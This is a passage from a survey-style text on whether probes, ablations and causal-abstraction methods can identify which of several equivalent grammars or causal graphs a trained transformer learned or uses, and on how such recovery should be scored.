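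The theorem has exceptions of measure zero. For example, if a variable changes only the spread of an outcome and the agent's success depends only on the average, the variable never affects the best decision, so it can't be inferred from the agent's choices. A more serious restriction is that the agent's decision must not affect the environment. This allows tasks such as classification but excludes most tasks in which an agent takes a series of actions that change its situation. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up in which, according to its title, the result holds "even under mediation", meaning when decisions do affect the environment.

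The theorem doesn't remove the limit on recovery. An agent that has seen only the survey table can't tell which guess is right after the campaign. It can meet the theorem's conditions only if its training included interventions, or if it relies on assumptions that happen to be true. The theorem also doesn't specify how the agent represents what it knows. The observer reconstructs the graph from the agent's decisions across many interventions, and the proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could read the same graph from the agent's weights.

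## What probes trained on planted labels can show

In several studies, researchers trained transformers on strings from a planted grammar and then found that grammar's symbols in the network's activations. This seems to contradict the limit on recovery, because the researchers apparently recovered the planted trees from a model trained only on strings.

The extractor in these studies is a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a label, such as the nonterminal above a word, from a model's internal activations. Researchers train the probe on correctly labeled examples and leave the model unchanged. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023) explains that a probe is mathematically an ordinary supervised model and differs only in its purpose, which is to find out what information the activations hold rather than to produce the best parse trees. When a probe predicts syntax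 well, researchers usually argue that the model implicitly encodes syntax, as *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) describes.

### Reading a planted tree from hidden states

Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict, for every token and every level of the tree, which nonterminal the token belongs to and whether a phrase ends there. Each prediction is a linear function of the last layer's hidden states at all positions. The probes need every position because the tokens so far often don't determine which phrase a token is in. They were trained on about 1.8 million freshly sampled sequences, with labels from the planted trees.

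These are the accuracies on the hardest of their main grammars, for a GPT-2-sized model and for the same network with random weights:

| Level of the tree | Nonterminal, trained | Nonterminal, random | Phrase end, trained | Phrase end, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the tokens | 100% | 71.3% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Two above the tokens | 97.5% | 49.9% | 98.8% | 85.6% |
| Three above the tokens | 94.8% | 44.6% | 99.0% | 94.8% |
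| Two below the root | 92.9% | 59.1% | 99.5% | 98.1% |
| Just below the root | 93.5% | 68.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |

Without the random network for comparison, the phrase-end results would look better than they are. A typical string has about 250 tokens, and the root splits into only two or three phrases, so a probe that always predicted "no phrase ends here" would be right about 99% of the time at the top level. On the nonterminals, the trained network beats the random one by 25 to 50 percentage points, so training made them much easier to read. Accuracy just below the root also rose during training, from 71% after 2,500 steps to 93% after 100,000.

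Allen-Zhu and Li probed only some of the grammars they trained on. Some of the grammars have rules that rewrite a symbol as a single other symbol, which gives many strings several trees. They call probing "not meaningful" for these grammars because most tokens have no unique label. To probe a grammar with such rules, they kept generating grammars until they found one whose sampled strings each had a single tree.

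### What the labels add

If a grammar is unambiguous, a string's tree is a function of the string. The same is true of any equivalent unambiguous grammar. So if a network's activations contain enough information to reconstruct the string, one function of the activations gives the tree under the planted grammar, and another gives the tree under an equivalent grammar. A flexible enough probe can learn either function, depending on which labels the experimenter supplies.

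The left-branching and right-branching grammars for strings of a's make this easy to check. Label each a with the number of S's above it in the tree. For aaaa, the labels are:

| Grammar | 1st a | 2nd a | 3rd a | 4th a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S → a S, S → a | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| S → S a, S → a | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In a string of n a's, the a at position i has label i in the right-branching tree and n + 1 − i in the left-branching tree. A linear probe that can read the position and the length therefore predicts both sets of labels perfectly. Many transformers receive each token's position as part of their input, so the probe would need very little of what the network had learned to predict the labels.

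If the experimenter picks one of the two grammars by tossing a coin and trains a probe on labels from it, the probe returns the right trees every time. An extractor that uses only the weights can't do better than 50%, so the probe's extra information comes from the labels. A probe trained on the same model with labels from the other grammar would return the other trees just as reliably.

The choice of label can even create a false preference for one grammar. Suppose the model reads from left to right and the probe may use only the state at the current token. That state can contain the token's position i but not the string's length, because the model hasn't read the rest of the string. The probe then succeeds with the right-branching labels in the table and fails with the left-branching ones. If the label is instead the number of a's in the smallest S that contains the token, the two formulas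 swap. The left-branching label is then i, and the results appear to favour the left-branching grammar.

Probes can't reliably identify the tree when the string doesn't determine it. The grammar with S → S S gives aaa two equally likely trees, so no probe can identify which one produced a particular copy of aaa with more than 50% accuracy on average.

### What a probe's accuracy measures

A probe's accuracy shows how easily the label can be read from the activations. In Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars, working out the tree from the string takes a lot of computation, even for someone who knows the rules. If a linear probe can read the tree from a trained network but not from a random one, the trained network has already done much of that computation. This is a finding about the model, but it doesn't identify the generator. It also reveals little about how the network did the computation, since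 a variant whose attention always averaged over fixed windows, whatever the string contained, gave almost the same probe accuracies.

The random network shows how much of the accuracy depends on training. To measure how much the probe could learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang introduced *control tasks* in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). These tasks use random labels, which only the probe itself can learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control labels. A probe that scores 97% on real labels and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of seven points, so most of its accuracy may come from the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than multilayer probes with similar accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li report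 results for a random network but not for a control task.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports results with control labels for several formal tasks, including a language of nested brackets. On the brackets, its probes reached 100% accuracy with the real labels. With labels shuffled between sequences, they stayed at about 24%, the accuracy of guessing from position alone. The probes therefore read the real labels from the activations rather than simply memorising them.

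But high selectivity is compatible with either the planted grammar or an equivalent unambiguous one. A probe should fail on shuffled control labels because they have no connection to the string, whereas the labels from both grammars depend on it.

A label that is easy to read from a model's activations may also play no part in its predictions. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers on three planted PCFGs and examined them with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn, without labels, to describe activations using a few active features at a time. In a grammar of arithmetic expressions, one feature was active when the string needed exactly one more expression to be complete. The researchers set this feature to high, zero and negative values while the model completed four strings, which needed one, two, four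 and eight more expressions. The model produced the correct number every time. Changing a feature that matched adjectives in a simple English grammar also had no visible effect. The autoencoders' quality varied greatly with their settings, which may partly explain these results, but a feature's match with a grammar symbol is not enough to show that the model uses it.

Theoretical results show that a transformer can contain the planted parse. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* proves that transformers can run the inside-outside algorithm on sentences of bounded length for any PCFG, and that this algorithm is optimal for predicting missing words in PCFG data. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) constructs transformers whose neurons hold the parsing states that Allen-Zhu and Li found with probes. But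 a theorem that holds for any PCFG also holds for grammars that generate the same sentences with the same probabilities as the planted grammar but assign them different trees. Another transformer can therefore make the same predictions using those trees.

Some comparisons use the planted grammar without training a probe. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, trained transformers on pairs of synthetic languages that share only their upper-level rules. They then calculated from the planted rules what each layer of an optimal predictor could contain. In both the calculation and the trained transformers, the representations of a sentence and its translation were most similar in the middle layers. This is good evidence that the shared structure affects the network, but showing that the network reflects the planted rules rather than an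 equivalent grammar would require repeating the calculation for that grammar.

### Probing one model for two grammars

Given the argument about labels, a direct control is to train two probes of the same design on one trained model with its weights fixed. One probe is trained on trees from the planted grammar and the other on trees from an equivalent grammar.

Suitable pairs of grammars are easy to make. Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars contain rules of the form A → B C D. An experimenter can replace such a rule with either A → X D and X → B C, or A → B Y and Y → C D, where X and Y are new symbols with only one expansion each. Both versions give every string the same probability as the original, but the first groups B with C and the second groups C with D. Allen-Zhu and Li note that there are exponentially many ways of breaking up the three-symbol rules, although they mention this only in connection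 with parsing algorithms. The experiment wouldn't require training a new model, because the existing strings could have come from either version.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment, so the results predicted here are inferred from the argument. Both probes should do well, because a probe that can find B, C and D and tell that they share a parent has enough information to recover either grouping. If one probe does better, its grouping is easier to read from the network. The gap wouldn't show which grammar the experimenter planted, because models trained on strings from the other grammar would have the same gap on average.

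The closest precedent, from natural language, is *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020), which probed the language models BERT and ELMo for two kinds of dependency tree. In a dependency tree, each word attaches directly to another word, called its head. Universal Dependencies (UD) emphasises links between content words, while Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) gives function words a larger role. In a clause with "has chased", UD makes "chased" the root and SUD makes "has" the root. The SUD trees were converted from the UD trees, so the two sets contain much the same information.

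The study covered 13 languages. On average, the probes for BERT attached about three percentage points more words to the correct head with UD than with SUD in the seventh layer, and four points more when they combined all layers. The gap exceeded ten points for Italian and Japanese, but the probes were not more accurate with UD for Basque or Turkish. The size of the gap was related to differences in the shapes of the trees. Kulmizev and colleagues then trained full parsers on top of BERT, which also adjusted BERT's weights. These parsers attached 89.9% of words correctly with UD and 89.6% with SUD, a difference that was not statistically significant.

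The parsers could thus learn both kinds of tree about equally well, although the probes recovered UD trees more easily. The difference in probe results reflects how BERT arranges its information and is weak evidence that UD is the better description of language. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) warns that conclusions about a model's syntax may depend on which formalism researchers probe for. But these formalisms are ways of annotating sentences, not planted grammars with identical string distributions, so the precedent supports the prediction only by analogy.

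### Training on root labels

An experimenter can also put labels into the model's own training data. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart do this in *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics*. They label each training sentence with the nonterminal at the root of its tree, and their networks learn to predict this label.

Their grammars have L layers of rules and v symbols at each level. Each nonterminal has some rules that produce two symbols and some that produce three, all drawn at random. No two rules in a layer have the same right-hand side, but sentences can still be ambiguous because the rules differ in length. For example, abc could come from one three-symbol rule, or from a rule that produces ab followed by a phrase that begins with c. The researchers control how often this happens by setting f, the fraction of all possible pairs and triples that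 appear in rules. With 16 symbols and f = 1/4, rules produce 64 of the 256 possible pairs. Almost every sentence fits only one root when f is small, but many fit several when f is large, so even a perfect classifier makes mistakes.

Parley and colleagues describe an algorithm that learns the rules from the bottom up. The root affects a pair of tokens with a common parent only through that parent, so pairs that come from the same nonterminal have the same pattern of correlations with the root labels. The algorithm groups pairs with matching patterns and treats each group as a nonterminal. It then subtracts the correlations due to the pairs inside each triple, assigns the triples to these groups, and repeats the process one level up. The researchers prove that, for large vocabularies and exact statistics, the algorithm recovers the rules up to renaming of the nonterminals.

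They conjecture that deep networks learn in a similar way and need a number of training sentences proportional to

P* = (p₂²/2)^(1−L) × v × m₃ × m₂^(L−1)

Here m₂ and m₃ are the numbers of two-symbol and three-symbol rules per nonterminal, and p₂ is the probability of using a two-symbol rule. With v = 16, f = 1/4 and p₂ = 1/2, each nonterminal has four two-symbol rules and 64 three-symbol rules. P* is then 32,768 for two layers and 1,048,576 for three.

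Experiments with convolutional networks supported this formula. When the researchers divided the training set size by P*, the learning curves for different vocabulary sizes nearly coincided. In highly ambiguous grammars, the loss levelled off at the lowest value any classifier could achieve. Transformers followed the same scaling in the low-ambiguity grammars tested. With three layers of rules, however, they needed far more data than a network with the rule lengths built into its design. These experiments measure how much data the networks need, so they are only indirect evidence that the networks infer rules as the algorithm does.

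The root labels also give the networks information that the strings lack. Suppose a grammar has two equally likely roots, P and Q, each with two equally likely rules:

- P → a b, P → a c a
- Q → b a, Q → c c b

Each of the four strings has probability 1/4. If P and Q swap their three-symbol rules, the strings and their probabilities stay the same, so no extractor could detect the swap from strings alone. A single example of aca labeled P is enough to distinguish the original grammar from the swapped one.

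The same exchange is possible in Parley and colleagues' grammars, because all roots are equally likely and so are all rules of the same length for a given nonterminal. One grammar they use as an example has three roots, each with one two-symbol rule and two three-symbol rules. The six three-symbol rules can be divided among the roots in 90 ways, all of which give the same distribution over strings. Since the rules are random, the 90 versions are equally likely, and an extractor given only strings can pick the right one at most once in 90 attempts on average. Root labels can reveal the division because they show which sentences come from which root.

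A language model trained to predict the next token would not get this help, and Parley and colleagues leave that case to future work. Root labels are also useless if the grammar has only one root symbol. In the left-branching and right-branching grammars for strings of a's, the label would always be S.

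## Which of the equivalent generators the model itself uses

If several grammars give every string the same probability, we can't tell from a trained model's weights which of them produced its training data. We might still be able to tell which grammar, if any, the model computes with, because the weights determine everything it does.

Consider two grammars that generate only the strings abx, aby, cdx and cdy:

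| Grammar L | Grammar R |
|---|---|
| S → P x, S → P y | S → a Q, S → c T |
| P → a b, P → c d | Q → b x, Q → b y |
| | T → d x, T → d y |

If all the rules for a symbol are equally likely, grammars L and R both give each string probability 1/4. But L groups abx as ((a b) x), and R groups it as (a (b x)). It isn't obvious what it would mean for a model that predicts these strings to use one grammar rather than the other.

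### Quine and Chomsky on unconscious rules

Philosophers and linguists have argued about the same problem in human speakers. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two Danish schools that teach boys English from different grammars that allow exactly the same sentences. Both grammars *fit* every boy's speech, because they describe it correctly. But each grammar *guides* only the boys who learned it, since Quine counts a rule as guiding people only if they know it and can state it. Neither grammar guides native speakers, although both fit their speech. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the similar example of a cyclist whose turns obey complicated equations that the cyclist doesn't need to know.

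Noam Chomsky and his followers claimed that native speakers follow one particular system of rules without being able to state it, and that a different system would describe them wrongly even if it allowed the same sentences. Quine asked what evidence could support this. Suppose one grammar divides the string ABC into AB and C, and an equivalent one divides it into A and BC. Judgements about which sentences are acceptable can't decide between them. Asking speakers for the real parts of ABC doesn't help either, because nobody has said what would make an answer correct. Quine accepted that other behaviour might decide the matter, such as which inferences or rewordings speakers accept, but he wanted the linguists to state their criteria.

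Chomsky replied, for example in *Reflections on Language* (1975), that linguists are in the same position as other scientists. Evidence never narrows the possible theories to one, and there is no reason to exclude any kind of evidence in advance. Psychologists had already run some experiments. In 1965, Jerry Fodor and Thomas Bever played listeners a sentence with a click somewhere in it, and found that people tended to report the click as closer to a boundary between phrases than it was. Such a result could be evidence about whether AB or BC is a unit, even though both grammars allow the same sentences.

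Researchers can examine a network much more closely than they can examine a human speaker. They can record every activation, disable any part, and repeat the training from the beginning. But they still need a criterion for which pattern in the weights would count as using L, because access to the weights doesn't settle that.

### Abilities that appear and disappear together

Gareth Evans proposed a criterion in 1981, as Wright explains in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986). Evans considered a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences. One theory of the language lists the meaning of each sentence. Another has 21 statements, one for each name, one for each predicate, and one about how they combine. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning.

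For Evans, a theory describes a speaker correctly if its parts match the states that cause the speaker's understanding. The list implies 100 such states. The other theory implies 20, one for each word, so that every sentence depends on two states and every state contributes to ten sentences. Two kinds of evidence could show which is right:

- **Acquisition:** if speakers have met a name and a predicate only in separate sentences, can they understand the two together?
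- **Loss:** when speakers forget a name, do they lose all ten sentences that contain it, or just one?

In 1987, Martin Davies added a harder case, a third theory that has no statement about combination. Instead, each predicate's statement describes the result of putting any name before it. This theory predicts the same patterns of acquisition and loss as the theory with 21 statements, so Davies proposed looking at revision as well. If speakers changed what it means to join a name to a predicate, the theory with 21 statements would need only one revision, while the third theory would need ten.

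Wright agreed that such data would be highly significant, but doubted that they would support a theory of meaning. Someone could keep the list of 100 meanings and add a claim about causes, for instance that a single brain state is involved in understanding every sentence that contains a given name. Wright also saw no reason why brain states should match the statements of a theory one to one.

Davies later denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge in this sense, but Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that some architectural features of large language models meet Davies's conditions.

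In a network, the counterpart of loss is *ablation*. Researchers disable a component, for example by setting its output to zero, and record which predictions get worse. If a network used L or R, losing one rule would have effects like these:

| Lost rule | Strings lost |
|---|---|
| P → a b (in L) | abx, aby |
| S → P x (in L) | abx, cdx |
| S → a Q (in R) | abx, aby |
| Q → b x (in R) | abx |

If disabling a component removes abx and cdx and nothing else, L is a better description than R, because R has no rule that those two strings share. If it removes only abx, R is better. But a model can also predict these strings without grouping anything, by starting with a or c, following a with b and c with d, and then outputting x or y with equal probability. Damage that stops it from outputting x would remove abx and cdx together, as would happen if the model used L. So ablation can be evidence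 against R without showing that the model uses L.

For a network, the counterpart of acquisition is the order in which it learns, or how it handles strings missing from its training data. Suppose the training data leave out cdy. The other three strings still use every rule of L, so a model that has learned those rules can produce cdy. R needs the rule T → d y to produce cdy, and no other string uses that rule. A model that gives cdy a high probability is therefore behaving more like L. This shows which grammar training favours when the data fit both, but it does not show which one the experimenter planted.

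### Hierarchical and linear rules

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments of this kind. In one task, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions by moving a verb such as "does" to the front. A *linear* rule moves the first such verb in the sentence, while a *hierarchical* rule moves the one that belongs to the main clause. The two rules agree on every question in the training data but disagree on a sentence like "My dog who doesn't bark does run", where the linear rule produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who bark does run?"

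Transformers trained to predict every word of both the statement and the question followed the hierarchical rule on about 75% of test questions, averaged over five random seeds, and some seeds reached 100%. Transformers trained with other objectives, such as predicting only the question, averaged at most 60% at any network size tested. So the training objective affects which rule a model follows when both rules fit the training data.

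Ahuja and colleagues looked for the rules inside a model by switching off some of its attention heads and leaving the weights unchanged. One partly trained model got 30% of the test questions right. With one selection of heads, it followed the hierarchical rule on all of them, and with another it always followed the linear rule. They could find the linear selection from about 6,000 training steps and the hierarchical one from about 9,000, when the whole network still got only 5% right. They could still find both for most of the remaining training, even as the whole network's behaviour moved towards the hierarchical rule.

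The search for the hierarchical heads used 100 labelled test examples, so the labels may have contributed to the result, as they can with a probe. But the same search failed on networks with random weights, which suggests that the trained networks had learned both rules. When the researchers added 10,000 training examples that only the hierarchical rule explains, they could no longer find a selection of heads that followed the linear rule, even with 128 combinations of search settings. They also trained models with one attention head per layer and, on average, found neither rule in them, although these models did better on the test questions than models with four heads. A model may therefore not use exactly one of the candidate rules.

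Ahuja and colleagues then wrote explicit grammars for a simpler task, choosing a singular or plural verb. In their context-free grammar, the verb agrees with its subject, and in their regular grammar, it agrees with the nearest noun. Each grammar generates 180 sentence types, which are patterns such as "determiner, singular noun, verb". The researchers trained transformers on the 120 types that both grammars generate. On new types for which the two rules require different verbs, the models chose the verb that agrees with the subject almost every time.

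The researchers' explanation is that the context-free grammar gives the simplest good account of the training data. They scored each grammar by adding the logarithm of its prior probability, which is higher for simpler grammars, to the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Grammar | Simplicity | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | −367 | −639 | −1006 |
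| Regular | −619 | −616 | −1235 |
| Any category can follow any other | −58 | −2297 | −2355 |

The regular grammar fits slightly better but needs 63 rules, compared with 38 for the context-free grammar. In a test with a smaller pair of grammars that share only 12 sentence types, the grammar in which any category can follow any other had the best total score. The transformers trained in that test showed no preference between the linear and hierarchical rules. Simplicity could explain the results for both datasets, but two datasets are not much evidence for a general link between simplicity and what transformers learn.

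The context-free and regular grammars also aren't equivalent. Each generates 60 sentence types that the other doesn't, and they agree on the training data only because the researchers left those types out. A single test sentence can therefore show which rule a model follows, whereas no sentence can distinguish L from R.

L and R would also get the same score for fit, so only simplicity could separate them. L is simpler, with four rules to R's six. If training favours simple grammars, networks will tend to resemble L even when the experimenter planted R. The left-branching and right-branching grammars for strings of a's are mirror images, so they are equally simple. Any preference between them would have to come from something else, such as the direction in which the network reads.

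### Training on part of the grammar first

The order of the training data can also affect how a network represents a grammar. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) studied this with *subgrammars*. The main kind is a nonterminal and all the rules that can apply below it. In L, the symbol P and its two rules form a subgrammar that generates ab and cd.

Schulz and colleagues trained 30 small transformers, each with a different seed, on a grammar that resembles Python code. They trained another 30 on a subgrammar first and then on the full grammar. They then scored how similar the activations were between networks trained the same way, from 0 to 1. With 20 rounds of subgrammar training, the average similarity of the attention layers in two-layer networks rose from 0.249 to 0.303 on strings of the full grammar, and from 0.288 to 0.348 on strings of the subgrammar. In the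 other layers, which process each position separately, similarity on full-grammar strings fell slightly, from 0.535 to 0.511. The attention layers of the networks trained on the subgrammar first also separated strings that contained the subgrammar more clearly from those that didn't.

Early training therefore has effects that persist after later training on the full grammar. But the subgrammar strings can reveal the planted grammar, since an experimenter who plants L would start with ab and cd, while one who plants R might start with bx and by.

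An experimenter could therefore test an extractor by training one network first on ab and cd, training another first on bx, by, dx and dy, and then training both on the four full strings. If the extractor gives the same answer for both networks, either the later training erased the difference between them or the extractor missed it.

Schulz and colleagues also found that their networks improved on all subgrammars at the same time instead of mastering the simple ones first. If this is typical, the order of learning may reveal little about which grammar a network uses. They prove that a model's excess loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the true distribution, is the sum of one term for each of the grammar's main parts. The theorem holds for any PCFG, so the same loss can also be split into terms for the parts of R. Parallel progress on the parts of L therefore wouldn't show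 that the network uses L. Schulz and colleagues tested only unambiguous grammars and didn't compare equivalent ones.

### Many explanations of one network

Even if a researcher sets the data aside and studies a single fixed network, there may be more than one acceptable account of what it computes. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check a huge number of candidate explanations. Their first example has two inputs, two layers of three neurons, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Logic gates can compute this in several ways, including:

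- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Méloux and colleagues tried two common strategies for explaining the network. One starts by looking for a *circuit*, a part of the network that still gives the right outputs when everything else is removed. They found 85 perfect circuits. For each circuit, they counted the ways of labelling its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with its activations, and found about 536 on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

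The other strategy starts with a formula and looks for neurons that play the role of its intermediate gates. The test is an *interchange intervention*, which copies the activations of those neurons from a run on one input into a run on another. For example, some neurons might stand for "A or B" in the formula (A or B) and not (A and B). The formula's output is 0 whether both inputs are 0 or both are 1, but "A or B" is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. If the formula is a good account of the network, copying those neurons' activations from the second case into the first should change the output to 1. Méloux and colleagues tried two formulas, and 159 ways of matching them to neurons passed every such test. These included matches for both formulas, so the test didn't show which one the network used.

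They repeated the analysis on many networks. As the two middle layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. The numbers fell when a network had to compute several gates at once, up to about four.

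These counts overstate how much the explanations differ. A circuit with one extra neuron counts as a new circuit, and the same formula counts again if it matches different neurons. XOR has only four inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. An explanation of a language model has to hold for a vast number of strings. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear has to explain why. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers alone.

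An explanation arguably doesn't need to be unique if it predicts what the network does and lets people control it. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which this point came up. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that an intervention can activate normally dormant pathways, making the resulting explanation misleading. Wu and colleagues answered in 2024 that such an explanation still allows prediction and control. That may be enough for someone who wants to change a model's behaviour, but a researcher asking which grammar a model uses wants to know what happens without intervention.

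Stricter criteria could reduce the number of explanations, although choosing the simplest still left more than one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal reason for any parts it leaves out. This ambiguity differs from the limit on recovering the planted grammar. A better test could rule out a particular formula as the way a network computes XOR, but no test on the weights could determine whether the experimenter planted L or R.

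### Maps that do the work themselves

Networks trained on the same language can also process it in different ways. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) studied transformers trained on strings of correctly nested brackets with limited nesting depth. They proved that the attention pattern of a single layer can be almost random, rather than linking each closing bracket to the bracket it closes, while the network as a whole still works. In their experiments, ordinary training also produced very different solutions, even when they heavily restricted the architecture. A researcher who finds no sign of matched brackets in one attention head therefore can't conclude that the network ignores nesting. The result applies to methods that inspect parts of a network in isolation, so it doesn't rule out an explanation of the whole network.

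Interchange interventions account for how the rest of the network responds, but they depend on a map between the network's activations and the states of the proposed algorithm. Most researchers use linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any network matches any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. They also tested language models with random weights on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The models couldn't do the task, but flexible maps still matched them to an algorithm that could, with 100% accuracy on the interventions.

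Like a flexible probe, the map can do the parsing itself, whether the algorithm follows L or R. Allowing only linear maps limits how much of the parsing the map can do, but it assumes that networks linearly represent the information they use, which needs separate evidence.

### What equivalent predictors have in common

Some properties of a network don't depend on the training run at all. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, ask which linear properties all next-token predictors share if they give the same probabilities. In a typical language model, the last layer turns the context x into a list of numbers f(x), and each token y has its own list g(y). The model calculates the probabilities from products of these lists, so that for any two tokens y and z

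log P(y | x) − log P(z | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(z))

Two models with the same distribution must agree on this quantity for every context and every pair of tokens, but their values of f and g can differ. Suppose f(x) is (2, 1) and g(y) − g(z) is (1, 1), so their dot product is 2 + 1 = 3. If a second model doubles the first entry of every f(x) and halves the first entry of every g(y), the vectors become (4, 1) and (0.5, 1), and their dot product is still 2 + 1 = 3.

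If the two models have lists of the same length, and the contexts and tokens vary enough, the lists can differ only by a linear change of this kind. A linear readout that works on the last layer of one model then also works on the other's, once its weights are adjusted. Directions that are parallel in one model are also parallel in the other. Marconato and colleagues extend the analysis to cases with less variety, and show that under suitable conditions many linear properties hold either in all models with the same distribution or in none.

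A property that passes this test is a fact about the distribution rather than an accident of one training run, so it is worth extracting. But because L and R generate the same distribution, the property can't help us tell which of them is the planted grammar.

The result is also weaker for small synthetic languages. L and R have six terminals, plus an end-of-string marker, so there are seven tokens. The differences between seven lists span at most six dimensions. If the last layer has 64 entries, the probabilities constrain at most six dimensions of f(x) and leave at least 58 free. A probe that finds a planted symbol there may therefore fail on another network with exactly the same predictions. The probabilities don't directly constrain the earlier layers either, and the networks that Schulz and colleagues trained on the same grammar had an average similarity of only about 0.25 in their attention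 layers. Some of that difference may be harmless, because their measure ignores rotations but counts other linear changes, such as stretching one direction.

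## What should count as correct recovery

The same extracted answer can be right by one standard and wrong by another, so an experimenter has to choose a target before scoring anything. There are five main candidates:

1. the exact planted generator
2. any member of its equivalence class
3. the canonical form of the class
4. correct answers to every question on which all members agree
5. a set of members, or a probability for each, with abstention where they differ

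A small causal testbed shows how much the choice matters. The experimenter plants the chain A → B → C → D. A is a fair coin toss, and each later variable copies the one before it with a 10% chance of error. Three other graphs produce the same distribution with the same coin toss and error rate, so no odd-looking probability gives the planted graph away. But the four graphs disagree about what happens when someone sets B to 1:

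| Graph | P(A = 1) after do(B = 1) | P(C = 1) after do(B = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C → D | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A ← B → C → D | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A ← B ← C → D | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A ← B ← C ← D | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Suppose the experimenter plants each of the four equally often and tells the extractor that there are no hidden causes.

### Demanding the planted generator

Since the class has four equally likely members, no extractor can identify the planted graph more than 25% of the time on average. Scoring each arrow separately gives a higher number without any better extraction. B → A holds in three of the four graphs, C → D in three, and B → C in two, so an extractor that always outputs A ← B → C → D gets two of the three arrows right on average without using the model.

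Exact match is a good target when the data fit only one generator, as can happen in a time series, where causes precede their effects. When more than one generator fits, exact match favors extractors whose biases match the experimenter's preferences. Most of the studies that trained transformers on planted graphs or grammars used exact match, at least for the structure they looked for.

Researchers in grammar induction often compare the brackets in a learned grammar's trees with those in a treebank, a collection of sentences whose phrases linguists have marked. This comparison ignores the names of nonterminals but counts only one tree as correct for each sentence. If the treebank groups aaa as (a (a a)), a left-branching grammar scores lower even if it gives every string the right probability. With real text, the brackets reflect the annotators' conventions rather than a planted grammar.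 This may partly explain why Liang and Klein saw the likelihood of newspaper text rise while the accuracy of the trees fell.

### Accepting any member, or one representative

If any member of the class counts as correct, an extractor can score 100% on the chain. It is scored on everything the observations can show about the graph and isn't penalised for an unlucky guess about the rest. But A ← B ← C ← D also gets full marks, even though every arrow in the planted graph is reversed. Someone who saw only the perfect score might use that graph and wrongly predict that setting B changes A.

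The canonical form avoids this problem for causal graphs. No edge of the chain is compelled, so its CPDAG is A – B – C – D, and an extractor that returns these three undirected edges leaves their directions unspecified. Researchers in causal discovery often score methods this way. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) compared the graphs that several algorithms returned with the true DAG and with its Markov equivalence class. When an algorithm returned a single DAG, they found its equivalence class before making the second comparison.

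Some canonical forms are single members of the class they represent, and may have features that other members lack. The minimal automaton that Vafa and colleagues used for scoring is one example. Another is Clark's canonical grammar for strings of a's, which allows every grouping even if the experimenter planted a grammar that allows only one. Matching such a form shows that the extractor found the right class, but it doesn't show which states or trees the generator has.

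Mixing two targets can also produce meaningless scores. Some algorithms return a CPDAG, and to compare it with a DAG, researchers must decide how to score the plain lines. Reisach and colleagues followed a common practice and gave each plain line its true direction wherever the true graph had an arrow there. On the chain, this rule would turn A – B – C – D into the planted graph every time. The exact-match score would be 100%, although the ceiling is 25%, and the extra accuracy would come entirely from the scoring rule. In their study the rule favoured the methods competing with their own, so it doesn't undermine their conclusions, but it would be a serious error in a testbed used to support claims about recovering directions.

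### Questions on which the class agrees

The experimenter can have an extractor answer questions instead of returning a graph or grammar, and count only the questions that have the same answer for every member of the class. For the chain, these include which variables are adjacent, whether A and D are independent given B, and how likely D is to be 1 when A is 1. A few questions about interventions also qualify. In all four graphs, B has at most one parent, so setting B changes at least one of A and C, but whether it changes A depends on the graph.

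Comparing a language model's probabilities with those of a planted PCFG is a test of this kind, since equivalent grammars give every string the same probability. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) ran such a test in *Transparency at the Source*. They wanted artificial data about as complex as English, so they derived a PCFG with 2.5 million rules from 500,000 automatically parsed sentences from books, then sampled 7.5 million sentences from it to train language models.

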